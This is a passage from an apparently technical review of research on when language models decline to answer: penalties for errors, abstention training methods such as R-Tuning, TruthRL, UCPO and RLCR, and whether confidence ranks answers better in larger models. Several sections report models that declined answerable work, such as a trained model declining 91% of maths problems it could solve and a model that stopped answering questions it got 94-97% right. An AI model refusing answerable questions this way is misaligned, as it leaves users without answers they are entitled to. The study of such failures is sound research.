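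One could also derive a falling trend from the same premises, because a larger model's guesses are right more often and it therefore loses more right answers by declining. Declining 100 doubtful questions gives up an expected 5 right answers if each guess has a 5% chance of being right, and 20 if the chance is 20%. OpenAI offers a different reason why size may not help. A small model with no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate its confidence. OpenAI gives no measurements to support this thought experiment.

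The best evidence that rewards matter is the training experiment by Shi and colleagues in the previous section, where giving both refusals and errors a reward of zero nearly eliminated refusals. The grading argument also depends on public leaderboards influencing what developers reward in training. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't test it.

### A penalty doesn't reorder the answers

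A more basic objection is that penalties change how many questions a model should answer without making it any better at choosing which. For the ten ranked answers in the first section, six right and four wrong, the best cut-off scores 4 points with a penalty of 1 and 2 points with a penalty of 3 or 9. A model that ranked all six right answers first would score 6 at any penalty. The actual score is lower because a confident mistake ranks third, and raising the penalty doesn't change the ranking.

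*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports this worry. In its experiments, a model's confidence predicted when it would abstain. A separate signal of correctness, read from the model's activations, added nothing to that prediction once confidence was known (an AUROC of 0.51, about chance). A model that is confident in a wrong answer will therefore probably not abstain.

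Kalai and colleagues respond to a related point, that only large models could manage this, by noting that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. In *OpenAI's Santosh Vempala Explains Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a discussion published by the software company Arize, Vempala described a model that is calibrated because it gives the same average probability every time. Like the model with constant 60% confidence in the first section, it can't identify any of its errors, so the objection about ranking still stands even though calibration takes less computation.

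### Do models follow a stated penalty?

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found less adjustment than the *Nature* experiment did. Abstention on Humanity's Last Exam hardly changed as the stated penalty varied from 0 to 100. The models' stated confidence was often informative, and applying a threshold to it afterwards would have avoided large losses at high penalties.

The most detailed criticism is Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). Moon gave the rubric from the *Nature* paper to 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and to some larger models. In half of the tests, Moon added this line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of 0.75, that line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. The threshold itself had almost no effect, as these abstention rates show.

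| Model | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.9 | *t* = 0.5, with line | *t* = 0.9, with line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 5% | 5% | 95% | 94% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 8% | 5% | 90% | 89% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |

Abstention that is already near 90% has little room to rise, but abstention rates without the line didn't rise either. The larger model in each pair was about as unresponsive to the threshold as the smaller one. Some models declined questions at a low threshold but answered them at a higher one, which makes no sense if their confidence in the answer stayed the same.

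Moon then told the models the probability that their own answer was right, so they didn't have to estimate it themselves. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Qwen3 14B reached 0.46, and in three model families the larger model responded more, so size may help models apply the rule. Qwen's greater responsiveness didn't carry over to decisions about its own answers, where abstention rose by only 3 points between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9.

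Applying the threshold outside the model worked better, though the weak P(True) signal limited the gains. Moon rescaled the models' P(True) scores using the correct answers to the test questions, then released only answers that scored above *t*. At a threshold of 0.5, this earned about 39% of what perfect selection would have gained over declining every question. It earned 10% at 0.75 and almost nothing at 0.9. These results may not extend to the strongest systems, because the models tested had relatively little knowledge and the frontier models in *Nature* did respond to the threshold.

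As a partial answer, Kalai and colleagues offer open rubrics as a test of whether a model adjusts to the stakes. They acknowledge that existing models may fail the test, but developers would then know what to work on. They also concede that users rarely state a threshold. In an ordinary conversation, even a model that followed every stated penalty would have to judge for itself how much harm a wrong answer could do.

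## Whether declining is a separately trained skill

Telling models the penalty for an error changed their answers too little, so researchers have also tried training them to abstain. To decline well, a model needs a signal that separates its likely errors from its likely right answers, a tendency to act on that signal, and a threshold that suits the stakes. Training could improve any of these. It could also just teach the model to answer more questions correctly, and most published scores don't separate that gain from better abstention.

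### R-Tuning: "I don't know" as a label

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and Lin, 2023) observed that ordinary instruction tuning makes a model complete an answer whether or not it has learned the facts. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the remedy *R-Tuning* proposed. The developer first finds the training questions that the model gets wrong, then fine-tunes it to respond to those with "I don't know" and to the others with the right answer. Another version keeps the right answer in every example and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure".

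R-Tuning made models better at answering questions within their knowledge and at declining questions outside it. The ability to decline also carried over to other tasks, and the R-Tuning paper calls it a "meta-skill".

A later test gives reason for doubt. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained a model this way on factual questions, labelling a question unknown if all 256 attempts at it were wrong. The trained model then declined 91% of the school mathematics problems it was given from GSM8K and solved 2%, whereas it had solved 83% before this training. In this case the habit of declining carried over to mathematics without any judgement about when to decline. The labels also go out of date during training, because they record what the model got wrong beforehand.

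### TruthRL: rewards of +1, 0 and −1

Reinforcement learning needs no fixed labels, because it scores the responses that the model writes during training. TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. It uses a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to each question and each response gets an advantage:

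advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. In a group with an abstention and a wrong answer, if everything except a right answer earns −1, both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Under TruthRL, the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer gets −1. In a group with an abstention and a right answer, the abstention gets −1. Training therefore encourages the model to decline questions that its other attempts get wrong and to answer those they get right.

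Wei and colleagues tested this on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents supplied for each. Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% of all questions, and its truthfulness score (right answers minus wrong ones) rose from 5.3 to 37.2. Right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, which accounts for about a third of the fall in wrong ones. A version rewarded only for accuracy answered 60.3% of questions correctly but almost never declined.

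The TruthRL model declined to answer 84.5% of a set of hard questions that hardly any method could answer. The researchers concluded that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge.

They also trained three sizes of Qwen2.5. The table shows the results after training, with the last column calculated from the others.

| Parameters | Right | Declined | Wrong | Wrong share of non-correct |
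|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 38.1% | 45.7% | 16.2% | 26% |
| 7 billion | 50.4% | 32.3% | 17.3% | 35% |
| 32 billion | 58.2% | 23.6% | 18.2% | 44% |

Before training, the last figure fell with model size, from 83% to 62%. After the same training, it rose with size because the larger models declined less often. These rewards favour answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and a more accurate model exceeds that threshold on more questions. Declining less therefore doesn't mean the larger models are worse at detecting errors. The share of given answers that were wrong fell with size, from 30% to 24%.

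### UCPO: a reward that moves

*UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a fixed reward for declining can teach a strong model never to decline and a weak one to decline everything. Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0.8 and a wrong answer earns 0. If a strong model produces seven right answers and one abstention, the group's average reward is 0.975, and training discourages declining because the abstention earned less than that. If a weak model produces seven wrong answers and one abstention, the average is 0.1, and training encourages declining because only the abstention earned more. In the experiments, a fixed reward of 0.5 or more led Llama 3.1 8B to decline nearly all its mathematics problems, while Qwen3 8B, which solves most of them, continued to answer almost all of them.

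UCPO compares right and wrong answers only with each other. An abstention gets the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

γ = [*W* / (*D* + *W*)] · (1 − *D*) − [*R* / (*R* + *W*)] · *D*,

where *R*, *W* and *D* are the shares of right, wrong and declined responses in the group. With three right, four wrong and one declined, γ is 0.65, so training encourages declining. With three right, one wrong and four declined, γ is −0.28, so training discourages it.

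On mathematics, UCPO raised the share of given answers that were right from 75.5% to 79.6% for Qwen and from 19.1% to 28.5% for Llama. On general multiple-choice questions, the share rose from 71.9% to 79.7% for Qwen and from 43.9% to 58.6% for Llama. The models achieved the gain on general questions by answering fewer of them, and an F1 score that also counts declined questions against the model fell by about a point for both.

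### RLCR: training the confidence instead

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to answer every question and state a confidence *q*. Their method, RLCR, gives a reward of

correct − (*q* − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and a wrong answer with 10% confidence earns only −0.01.

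If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of *p*, which earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. This increases with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If log loss replaced the Brier score, the model could sometimes earn more by giving an answer it knows is wrong. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, while an honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average.

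Qwen2.5-7B was trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The model trained with RLCR got 62.1% right, against 63.0% for the one trained on accuracy alone. The table compares the two models' confidence on HotpotQA and six other tests.

| Source of confidence | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-trained model, stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
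| Accuracy-trained model, answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict errors | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR mainly improved calibration, and the plain answer probability ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's confidence did. On the unfamiliar tests, RLCR's confidence ranked answers best, so training the confidence did improve discrimination. RLCR doesn't teach the model to decline, so whoever uses it has to choose the confidence threshold for declining.

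### Why trained answer rates bunch together

TruthRL's reward for declining should control how often a model answers. An answer with probability *p* of being correct earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for declining should lead the model to answer only when *p* exceeds 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. In the October 2026 paper that contrasts abstention training with selective answering, Zhang and colleagues retrained three models on three tests with each of these rewards. In eight of the nine combinations of model and test, coverage (the share of questions answered) varied by less than 5 percentage points across the rewards. Qwen3 8B, for example, answered 79%, 78% and 77% of TriviaQA questions.

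They then tried more extreme rewards for declining on Qwen2.5-7B. When the reward was −1, the same as for a wrong answer, the model answered almost every question. At −0.9, the share of questions it answered dropped abruptly, although it should have declined only when its chance of being right was below 5%. Raising the reward further changed little.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which probably contributes to this. In a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, a gap of 0.1 between their rewards then counts as much as a gap of 1. The model learns that declining is better than being wrong, but not how much better.

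Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove a related result for models that have come to decline nearly everything. If one of eight responses is a wrong answer and the other seven are abstentions, the wrong answer's advantage is −√7, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A developer who sets a penalty of 9 to get a 90% threshold is in effect training with a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%.

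They also explain how a model can reach that state. Suppose half the training questions are easy for it (90% right) and half are hard (10% right). A correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 4, and declining scores 0. The best policy answers only the easy half and averages 0.25 points per question, while answering everything averages −1.5. If a single internal tendency to answer controls both kinds of question, losses on the hard ones also make the model less likely to answer the easy ones. The average reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress, as the model stops answering altogether.

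Recovery is slow when the probability *P* that a model answers is near 0 or 1, because the pressure to change *P* is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 at *P* = 50% and 0.01 at *P* = 1%. The usual penalty for moving far from the original model does little to help, because its pull contains the same factor and weakens at the same time.

Che and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 500 questions it could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. Removing the rewards for the hard questions prevented the collapse in all three paired runs. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell just as fast and stayed low for about 6,000 steps before partly recovering.

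These experiments used training questions chosen to make answering everything a losing policy, and the model had to choose between answering and refusing at the first token. TruthRL's CRAG experiments did not meet the first condition, since the original Llama already gave more right answers than wrong ones. Coverage still fell from 85% to 76% and then 66% as the reward for declining rose from −0.5 to +0.5. But a marker that rejects good answers can also make answering a losing policy. When a crude rule-based marker replaced the language model that marked the answers, the trained model declined about 96% of the questions and got none right.

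The theory explains the loss of control better than it explains the answer rates that Zhang and colleagues saw. Their TruthRL models ended up answering between 19% and 92% of questions, depending on the model and test, and none declined every question.

### Better answers or better choices

A model with abstention training may give fewer wrong answers because it answers better, declines more often or chooses better what to decline. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues compared methods at the same coverage and split the risk into parts. Their identity is

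*r*(*c*) = *r*₀/*c* − *G*_ans − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) · *G*_dis,

where

- *r*₀ is the share of all questions that the starting model gets wrong,
- *c* is coverage,
- *G*_dis, distinguishing ability, is the share of declined questions that the starting model had got wrong,
- *G*_ans, answering ability, is the number of wrong answers that training corrects, minus the right answers it spoils, divided by the number of questions answered.

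With 1,000 questions, *r*₀ = 0.4, *c* = 0.7 and *G*_dis = 0.8, the starting model gets 400 wrong. The system declines 300 questions, and 80% of those, or 240, would have been errors. That leaves 160 errors in 700 answers, a risk of 0.229. If training also gives *G*_ans = 0.05, it removes another 35 errors (5% of 700), and the risk falls to 125/700, or 0.179. Declining 300 questions at random would have left the risk at about 0.4.

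The researchers applied this to Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of factual questions, with no documents to consult. They compared TruthRL with three ways of withholding the starting model's answers, each matched to TruthRL's coverage. The averages over the nine combinations of model and question set were as follows.

| Method | Distinguishing ability | Answering ability |
|---|---|---|
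| Average token probability | 59.47% | 0% |
| P(True) | 74.84% | 0% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.64% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 84.29% | 5.07% |

TruthRL looks much better than the weakest confidence score at choosing what to decline, but it has no advantage over semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Its remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered its risk by about 5 percentage points. Feng and colleagues had found something similar in image classifiers with a learned reject option.

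The comparison is slightly unfair to TruthRL. Semantic entropy needed ten extra responses to each question, while TruthRL needs only one response in total. *G*_dis also scores every abstention against the starting model's answers, so TruthRL loses credit for declining a question that it could answer before training but no longer can. TruthRL evidently learned to decline well, but an outside score could serve the same purpose.

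### Train for accuracy, then select

If better answers explain the advantage, a developer could train for accuracy alone and use a separate score to decide when to decline. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS, short for "train for accuracy, then post-hoc select". They trained with a reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else, then used either semantic entropy or a probe of the model's activations to identify and withhold low-confidence answers. The table gives the average risk at each rival method's coverage.

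| Rival method | Rival's risk | Semantic entropy, starting model | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, average of three rewards | 27.4% | 31.2% | 27.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than the untrained starting model paired with an outside score. The results for TruthRL were closer. TAPS with a probe had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average. That average difference came entirely from Qwen3 8B, where TAPS had 5 points lower risk. On the other two models combined, TruthRL had 0.3 points lower risk.

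The stronger argument for TAPS is that one trained model can serve both a cautious hospital and a casual quiz player with different thresholds, while TruthRL would need retraining for each and might not adjust even then. Adding a probe to a TruthRL model can block more answers but can't recover those the model never gave.

The evidence covers three open models of similar size and short factual questions that all have answers, so it can't show whether outside selection would catch a question with a missing fact. Each test also used a separately trained model, so the results don't show how well either approach transfers to new subjects. The probe is trained on answers marked right or wrong, so TAPS still involves training something to detect errors.

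### Abstention scores that follow the training

The best evidence for a trained skill concerns questions with no definite answer. Li and colleagues, whose audit of AbstentionBench found many doubtful labels, also used the benchmark to test a method they call cognitive pairwise training. It teaches a model to compare two worked solutions to the same mathematics problem:

1. Models of three sizes write many solutions to each problem.
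2. A much larger model compares them in pairs and judges whether one is more trustworthy, both are good or both are bad.
3. It judges each pair eight times, and the researchers keep the pair if at least five verdicts agree.
4. The model in training learns to reproduce the comparison and the verdict, from about 70,000 examples.

It then goes through ordinary mathematics training, and no stage includes examples that teach it to say "I don't know". The table shows abstention F1 scores on AbstentionBench with prompts that didn't mention declining.

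| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 52.1 | 48.3 | 54.2 |
| Standard mathematics training | 58.6 | 61.7 | 60.8 |
| The same, with about eight times as many worked solutions | 67.0 | 66.3 | 64.4 |
| Standard, then rewards for declining | 62.3 | 64.0 | 62.5 |
| Pairwise, then standard | 64.5 | 66.8 | 66.4 |

Model size made little difference to F1. With pairwise training, F1 rose by about 2 points from the smallest model to the largest, while mathematics accuracy rose from 55.8% to 69.4%. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.0, though it came from another family, Olmo 3, and was trained without reinforcement learning. At a single size, the score varied by about 5 to 8 points across the four kinds of training.

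Pairwise training also reduced the harm that reinforcement learning on mathematics does to abstention. In Llama 3.2 3B, the loss in F1 shrank from 14.9 points to 4.9. In the Qwen models, which had lost between 1.2 and 2.6 points, it shrank to at most half a point.

However, the table doesn't show that models need training in declining, because the method in the third row used only answerable problems and still beat pairwise training at the smallest size. When the researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on a mix that included 23,000 unanswerable problems, its F1 was higher than with pairwise training, but its accuracy on answerable questions was 76.7% instead of 85.2%. Rewarding models for declining worked best when the prompt asked for caution, with the 4-billion-parameter model scoring 74.9 instead of 62.3. These results suggest that learning to reason carefully helps a model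 detect flawed questions, and that direct abstention training mostly makes it more likely to decline.

### Stated confidence and the decision to decline

A model's stated confidence may reflect something other than its chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight models in two stages. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing what would follow. The model then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know".

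Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well the confidence predicted that choice and how well it predicted whether the answer was right. Averaged over 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating scale, the AUROC was 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. The gap was positive in 15 of 16 tests of reasoning models. There was no reliable gap for confidence calculated from the model's token probabilities.

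Stated confidence could predict whether a model declines better than it predicts whether the answer is correct, even if it reflected only the evidence for the answer. If a model declines whenever its confidence is below 60%, that confidence will predict the choice perfectly but correctness only as well as the evidence allows. To test this explanation in four models that answer without step-by-step reasoning, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness, at 0.49. Stated confidence therefore partly reflects a willingness to stand by an answer that is separate from the evidence that the answer is right.

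The model's activations show the same split. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on activations taken right after the answer, before any mention of declining, predicted whether the model would later decline with an AUROC of about 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Shifting the activations along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model declined.

This supports the view that deciding to decline is partly separate from detecting errors. The study examined finished models and not the stages of their training, so it doesn't show that training created the separation. Every model declined more often after wrong answers than after right ones, so their choices to decline weren't arbitrary.

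### The signal, its use and the threshold

On factual questions, abstention training appears to add little to the signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy detected errors in models without that training just as well as TruthRL did. Accuracy training can weaken the signal in a model's output while the information remains in its activations. In Zhang and colleagues' Llama model, it often made token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy worse at ranking answers, but a probe refitted after training stayed fairly stable. Training can also strengthen the signal in the output. After accuracy training, stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and RLCR raised that score to 0.69.

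The case for a separate skill is strongest in how models use the signal. The 1.5-billion-parameter model could still answer the questions it declined, and the models in Kumaran's study based their choices partly on something other than evidence of correctness. TruthRL shows that training can teach a model to act on the signal in a single response, without outside help. Li and colleagues' results only partly support this case, because an F1 score doesn't distinguish noticing a flaw in a question from acting on it.

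The evidence favours setting the threshold outside the model. TruthRL's rewards barely moved it, and UCPO had to change its reward from group to group to keep models from declining everything or nothing. Che and colleagues recommend training a model to answer every question and report a confidence, and applying the threshold only in use. With the same mixture of questions that had made the 1.5-billion-parameter model decline so often, this approach raised its coverage from 47% to about 80% and improved its accuracy and calibration. They read the confidence from the model's activations, so they haven't shown that a confidence stated in words would work equally well.

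## Whether confidence ranks answers better in larger models

A developer who uses an outside score to decide which answers to withhold needs that score to rank right answers above wrong ones. If this ranking improved with model size, selective prediction would get better as models grew, without special training. Studies from 2026 conflict on whether the ranking improves.

Of the two studies in the first section, *BAS* found a benefit from size and *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) found none. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) found a benefit in models that reason at length. A small medical study, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026), ranked GPT-5 first but GPT-4.1 mini below the smaller GPT-4.1 nano. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen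 for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models and found that the confidence of some highly accurate ones was useless for choosing which answers to withhold. *Know When You're Wrong* and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compare model sizes within a family.

| Study | Models and sizes | Source of confidence | Measure | Trend with size |
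|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BAS* | 12 models, from small to over 100 billion parameters | Stated percentage | BAS score, ECE, AURC | Generally better |
| Pandey and colleagues | Qwen3 (4 and 14 billion), GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion) | Doubt in the reasoning, plus stated percentage | AUROC | Rises from 0.7745 to 0.8406 |
| *Know When You're Wrong* | Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion), Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion) | Token probabilities | AUROC | 0.806 to 0.810 and 0.749 to 0.786 |
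| Kapikiran and colleagues | Four open models (3 to 120 billion) and GPT-4.1 | Best of nine probability scores | AUROC | None, all between 0.62 and 0.74 |
| Nazzal | Five GPT models, sizes undisclosed | Stated percentage | AUROC | Mixed: GPT-5 0.919, GPT-4.1 nano 0.873, GPT-4.1 mini 0.786, GPT-5 nano 0.644 |
| Cacioli | 20 models, from 1 billion upwards | Keep or withdraw the answer, bet on it or not | AUROC | Rises in some families, falls in others |
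| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3 (1.7 to 14 billion), OLMo 2 (7 and 13 billion) | Choice to solve or delegate, before trying | F1 | Flat or slightly down |

### Scores that improve with accuracy alone

Suppose a model and its larger versions all assign 95% confidence to every answer. The larger versions get more questions right, but their confidence still can't rank right answers above wrong ones, so AUROC stays at 0.5 as accuracy rises.

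| Accuracy | AURC | ECE | BAS score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.5 |

When a model's confidence carries no information about which answers are correct, every selection of answers has the same expected error rate, so AURC equals the error rate. Cutting errors from 40% to 20% then halves AURC, even though confidence ranks answers no better than before. ECE can also improve through accuracy alone. If a model always reports 95% confidence, its ECE is the gap between 95% and its accuracy, which falls to zero when accuracy reaches 95%. Some of the calibration gains that researchers saw in larger models between 2020 and 2022 may have come from rising accuracy in this way.

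*BAS* introduces the score in the fourth column. A right answer with confidence *s* scores *s*, and a wrong one scores *s* + ln(1 − *s*), which is −2.05 at 95% confidence. This is the average score for a user who accepts answers above a confidence threshold *t* and loses *t*/(1 − *t*) for each error, taken over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A model that declines every question scores 0. The score penalizes confident errors heavily, but it too rises when a model makes fewer mistakes, even if the model's confidence can't rank right answers above wrong ones.

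The trend in *BAS* rests on these three measures, so accuracy could explain much of it. Its published figures allow a rough correction. For an error rate *e*, a random order gives an AURC of *e* and a perfect order gives

*e* + (1 − *e*) · ln(1 − *e*).

At an error rate of 20%, these limits are 0.20 and 0.02. The "share remaining" calculated earlier for Gemma 3 is a model's position between them, from 100% for a random order to 0% for a perfect one. The values below are for three developers' models on SimpleQA and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

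| Model | SimpleQA error | AURC | Share remaining | MedQA error | AURC | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 89% | 0.89 | 100% | 20% | 0.11 | 50% |
| Mistral Medium | 80% | 0.74 | 82% | 15% | 0.08 | 49% |
| Mistral Large | 71% | 0.68 | 91% | 25% | 0.07 | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 0.89 | 90% | 20% | 0.10 | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.76 | 92% | 9% | 0.05 | 55% |
| Grok-3 Mini | 80% | 0.71 | 71% | 13% | 0.04 | 25% |
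| Grok-3 | 67% | 0.65 | 94% | 9% | 0.03 | 30% |

After correcting for error rate, there is little general trend for confidence to rank answers better in larger models. On SimpleQA, AURC falls by 0.21 from Mistral Small to Mistral Large, but the error rate falls by 0.18, so fewer errors account for most of the improvement. The margins of error on AURC are equivalent to roughly 5 to 15 points of share remaining, so most differences within a family are too small to interpret. Mistral Large clearly ranked its medical answers better than the smaller Mistral models did, even though it got more of them wrong. GPT-4o ranked its answers no better than GPT-4o mini on either test, and Grok-3 ranked its answers worse than Grok-3 Mini on SimpleQA.

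*BAS* also reports that asking Llama 3.3 70B for three candidate answers, with a probability for each, raised its BAS score on SimpleQA from −2.97 to −0.25 but hardly changed its accuracy or AURC. The score can therefore improve a great deal with little change in how well confidence ranks the answers.

### One model, several kinds of confidence

Pandey and colleagues count expressions of doubt in a model's reasoning, such as "maybe", and signs of checking, such as "let me verify". They divide the number of doubts by one more than the number of checks. Their SELFDOUBT score puts this ratio and the model's stated confidence on a common scale and combines them. Averaging their results over three multiple-choice tests gives the following AUROC values.

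| Source of confidence | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion | GPT-OSS, 20 billion | GPT-OSS, 120 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Doubt-to-checking ratio | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| SELFDOUBT (both combined) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Stated confidence improves steeply with model size, while the doubt-to-checking ratio barely changes. The smallest model's reasoning separated right from wrong answers fairly well (0.78), but its stated percentages lost much of that signal (0.65). Larger models may therefore be better at expressing their doubts as percentages without having more accurate doubts.

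The choice of confidence method can also make a good model appear unable to rank its answers. Kapikiran and colleagues tested GPT-OSS 120B on medical entrance exam questions. With P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being right, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. With the probability of the answer text, it was 0.74, the highest of any model and method on that test. P(True) may have failed because it is measured from a single letter the model gives immediately, while GPT-OSS normally reasons before it answers.

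They report the best of nine methods for each model on each test, which makes every model look better and hides such failures. Scores don't rise steadily with model size under a single method either. On MMLU questions without the answer options, P(True) scored between 0.66 and 0.67 for the three smallest models, 0.51 for GPT-OSS 120B and 0.62 for GPT-4.1.

Cacioli used a much coarser scale. Each model answered 524 questions on tasks such as learning rules and understanding other people, and for each answer chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. These choices give only four levels of confidence. Cacioli's screen flagged three models' confidence as invalid, and each had a different problem:

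- Alibaba's Qwen 80B Think withdrew only five answers. It made about 39 errors, so even if all five withdrawals had been errors, that choice alone would have given an AUROC of just 0.56. Its actual score was 0.52.
- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 94% of the time and made about 30 errors. It withdrew 18 answers, enough to reach 0.80 if it had picked errors, but 17 of the 18 were right. Its score was 0.52.
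- DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 82% of its answers, and 99% of those were right. Only a quarter of the answers it kept were right, for an AUROC of 0.03.

Qwen's low score is weak evidence about its ability to rank answers, because it hardly used the scale. Gemini's low score is better evidence that its confidence is uninformative, at least when expressed this way. DeepSeek-R1's ratings were highly informative about which answers were correct, but they ran in the wrong direction. Reversing the four-level scale would raise its AUROC to 0.97, so the model may have misinterpreted the options. A developer who trusted its ratings would still have released mostly errors, which supports Cacioli's advice to check a confidence signal before using it.

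Even among models that use a full probability scale, the same probability can correspond to different error rates. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Among answers with a probability of at least 90%, the error rate ranged from 1.7% to 12.8%, depending on the model.

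### Few errors, and some that aren't errors

AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so it becomes unreliable when a model makes few mistakes. Nazzal wrote 45 fictional cases in which a model had to distinguish probable Alzheimer-type decline from the cognitive effects of depression. Nine were deliberately undecidable. The other 36, each in three wordings, gave 108 scored answers per model.

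GPT-4.1 mini got four of these wrong and GPT-4.1 nano got six wrong. Moving one of the mini model's errors from the bottom of its ranking to the top would change its AUROC by about 0.25, nearly three times the gap between the two models, so their order could easily be due to chance. The difference between GPT-5 (0.919) and GPT-5 nano (0.644) is more convincing because it is much larger and GPT-5 nano made about 31 errors.

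GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC can't be calculated. Its average confidence was 79%, so it was underconfident by 21 points. Nazzal concludes that stronger models need harder cases.

A less obvious problem is that correct answers can be marked wrong because the answer key is faulty. Pandey and colleagues reviewed 54 answers that expressed no doubt but were marked wrong, and judged only 8 to be real errors. They attributed 30 to wrong keys or grading faults and 16 to ambiguous questions. One person made these judgements, so the split is approximate.

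Errors in the answer key lower AUROC most for accurate models. Suppose that on a test of 1,000 questions, the key wrongly marks 20 of each model's correct answers as incorrect. A strong model has 50 answers marked incorrect, 30 of them real errors, and a weaker model has 200, 180 of them real errors. Both models rank every real error below every correct answer, and the 20 mismarked answers are scattered at random among the other correct ones. The weaker model's AUROC is 0.95 and the stronger model's is 0.80, although they detect real errors equally well.

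### Comparing sizes within a family

Kapikiran and colleagues took each of their five models from a different series so that the result wouldn't depend on one developer's training. But this means that any two models that differ in size also differ in training. Part of the rise that Pandey and colleagues found has the same weakness, because their two smaller models are Qwen and their two larger ones are GPT-OSS.

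Comparisons within a family are more favourable to size.

| Study | Models, from smaller to larger | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Know When You're Wrong* | Qwen3, 4 and 30 billion | 78%, 85% | 0.81, 0.81 |
| *Know When You're Wrong* | Gemma 3, 4 and 12 billion | 72%, 82% | 0.75, 0.79 |
| Pandey and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 and 14 billion | – | 0.77, 0.79 |
| Pandey and colleagues | GPT-OSS, 20 and 120 billion | – | 0.79, 0.84 |
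| Cacioli | Gemma 3, 1, 12 and 27 billion | 60%, 86%, 88% | 0.48, 0.62, 0.63 |
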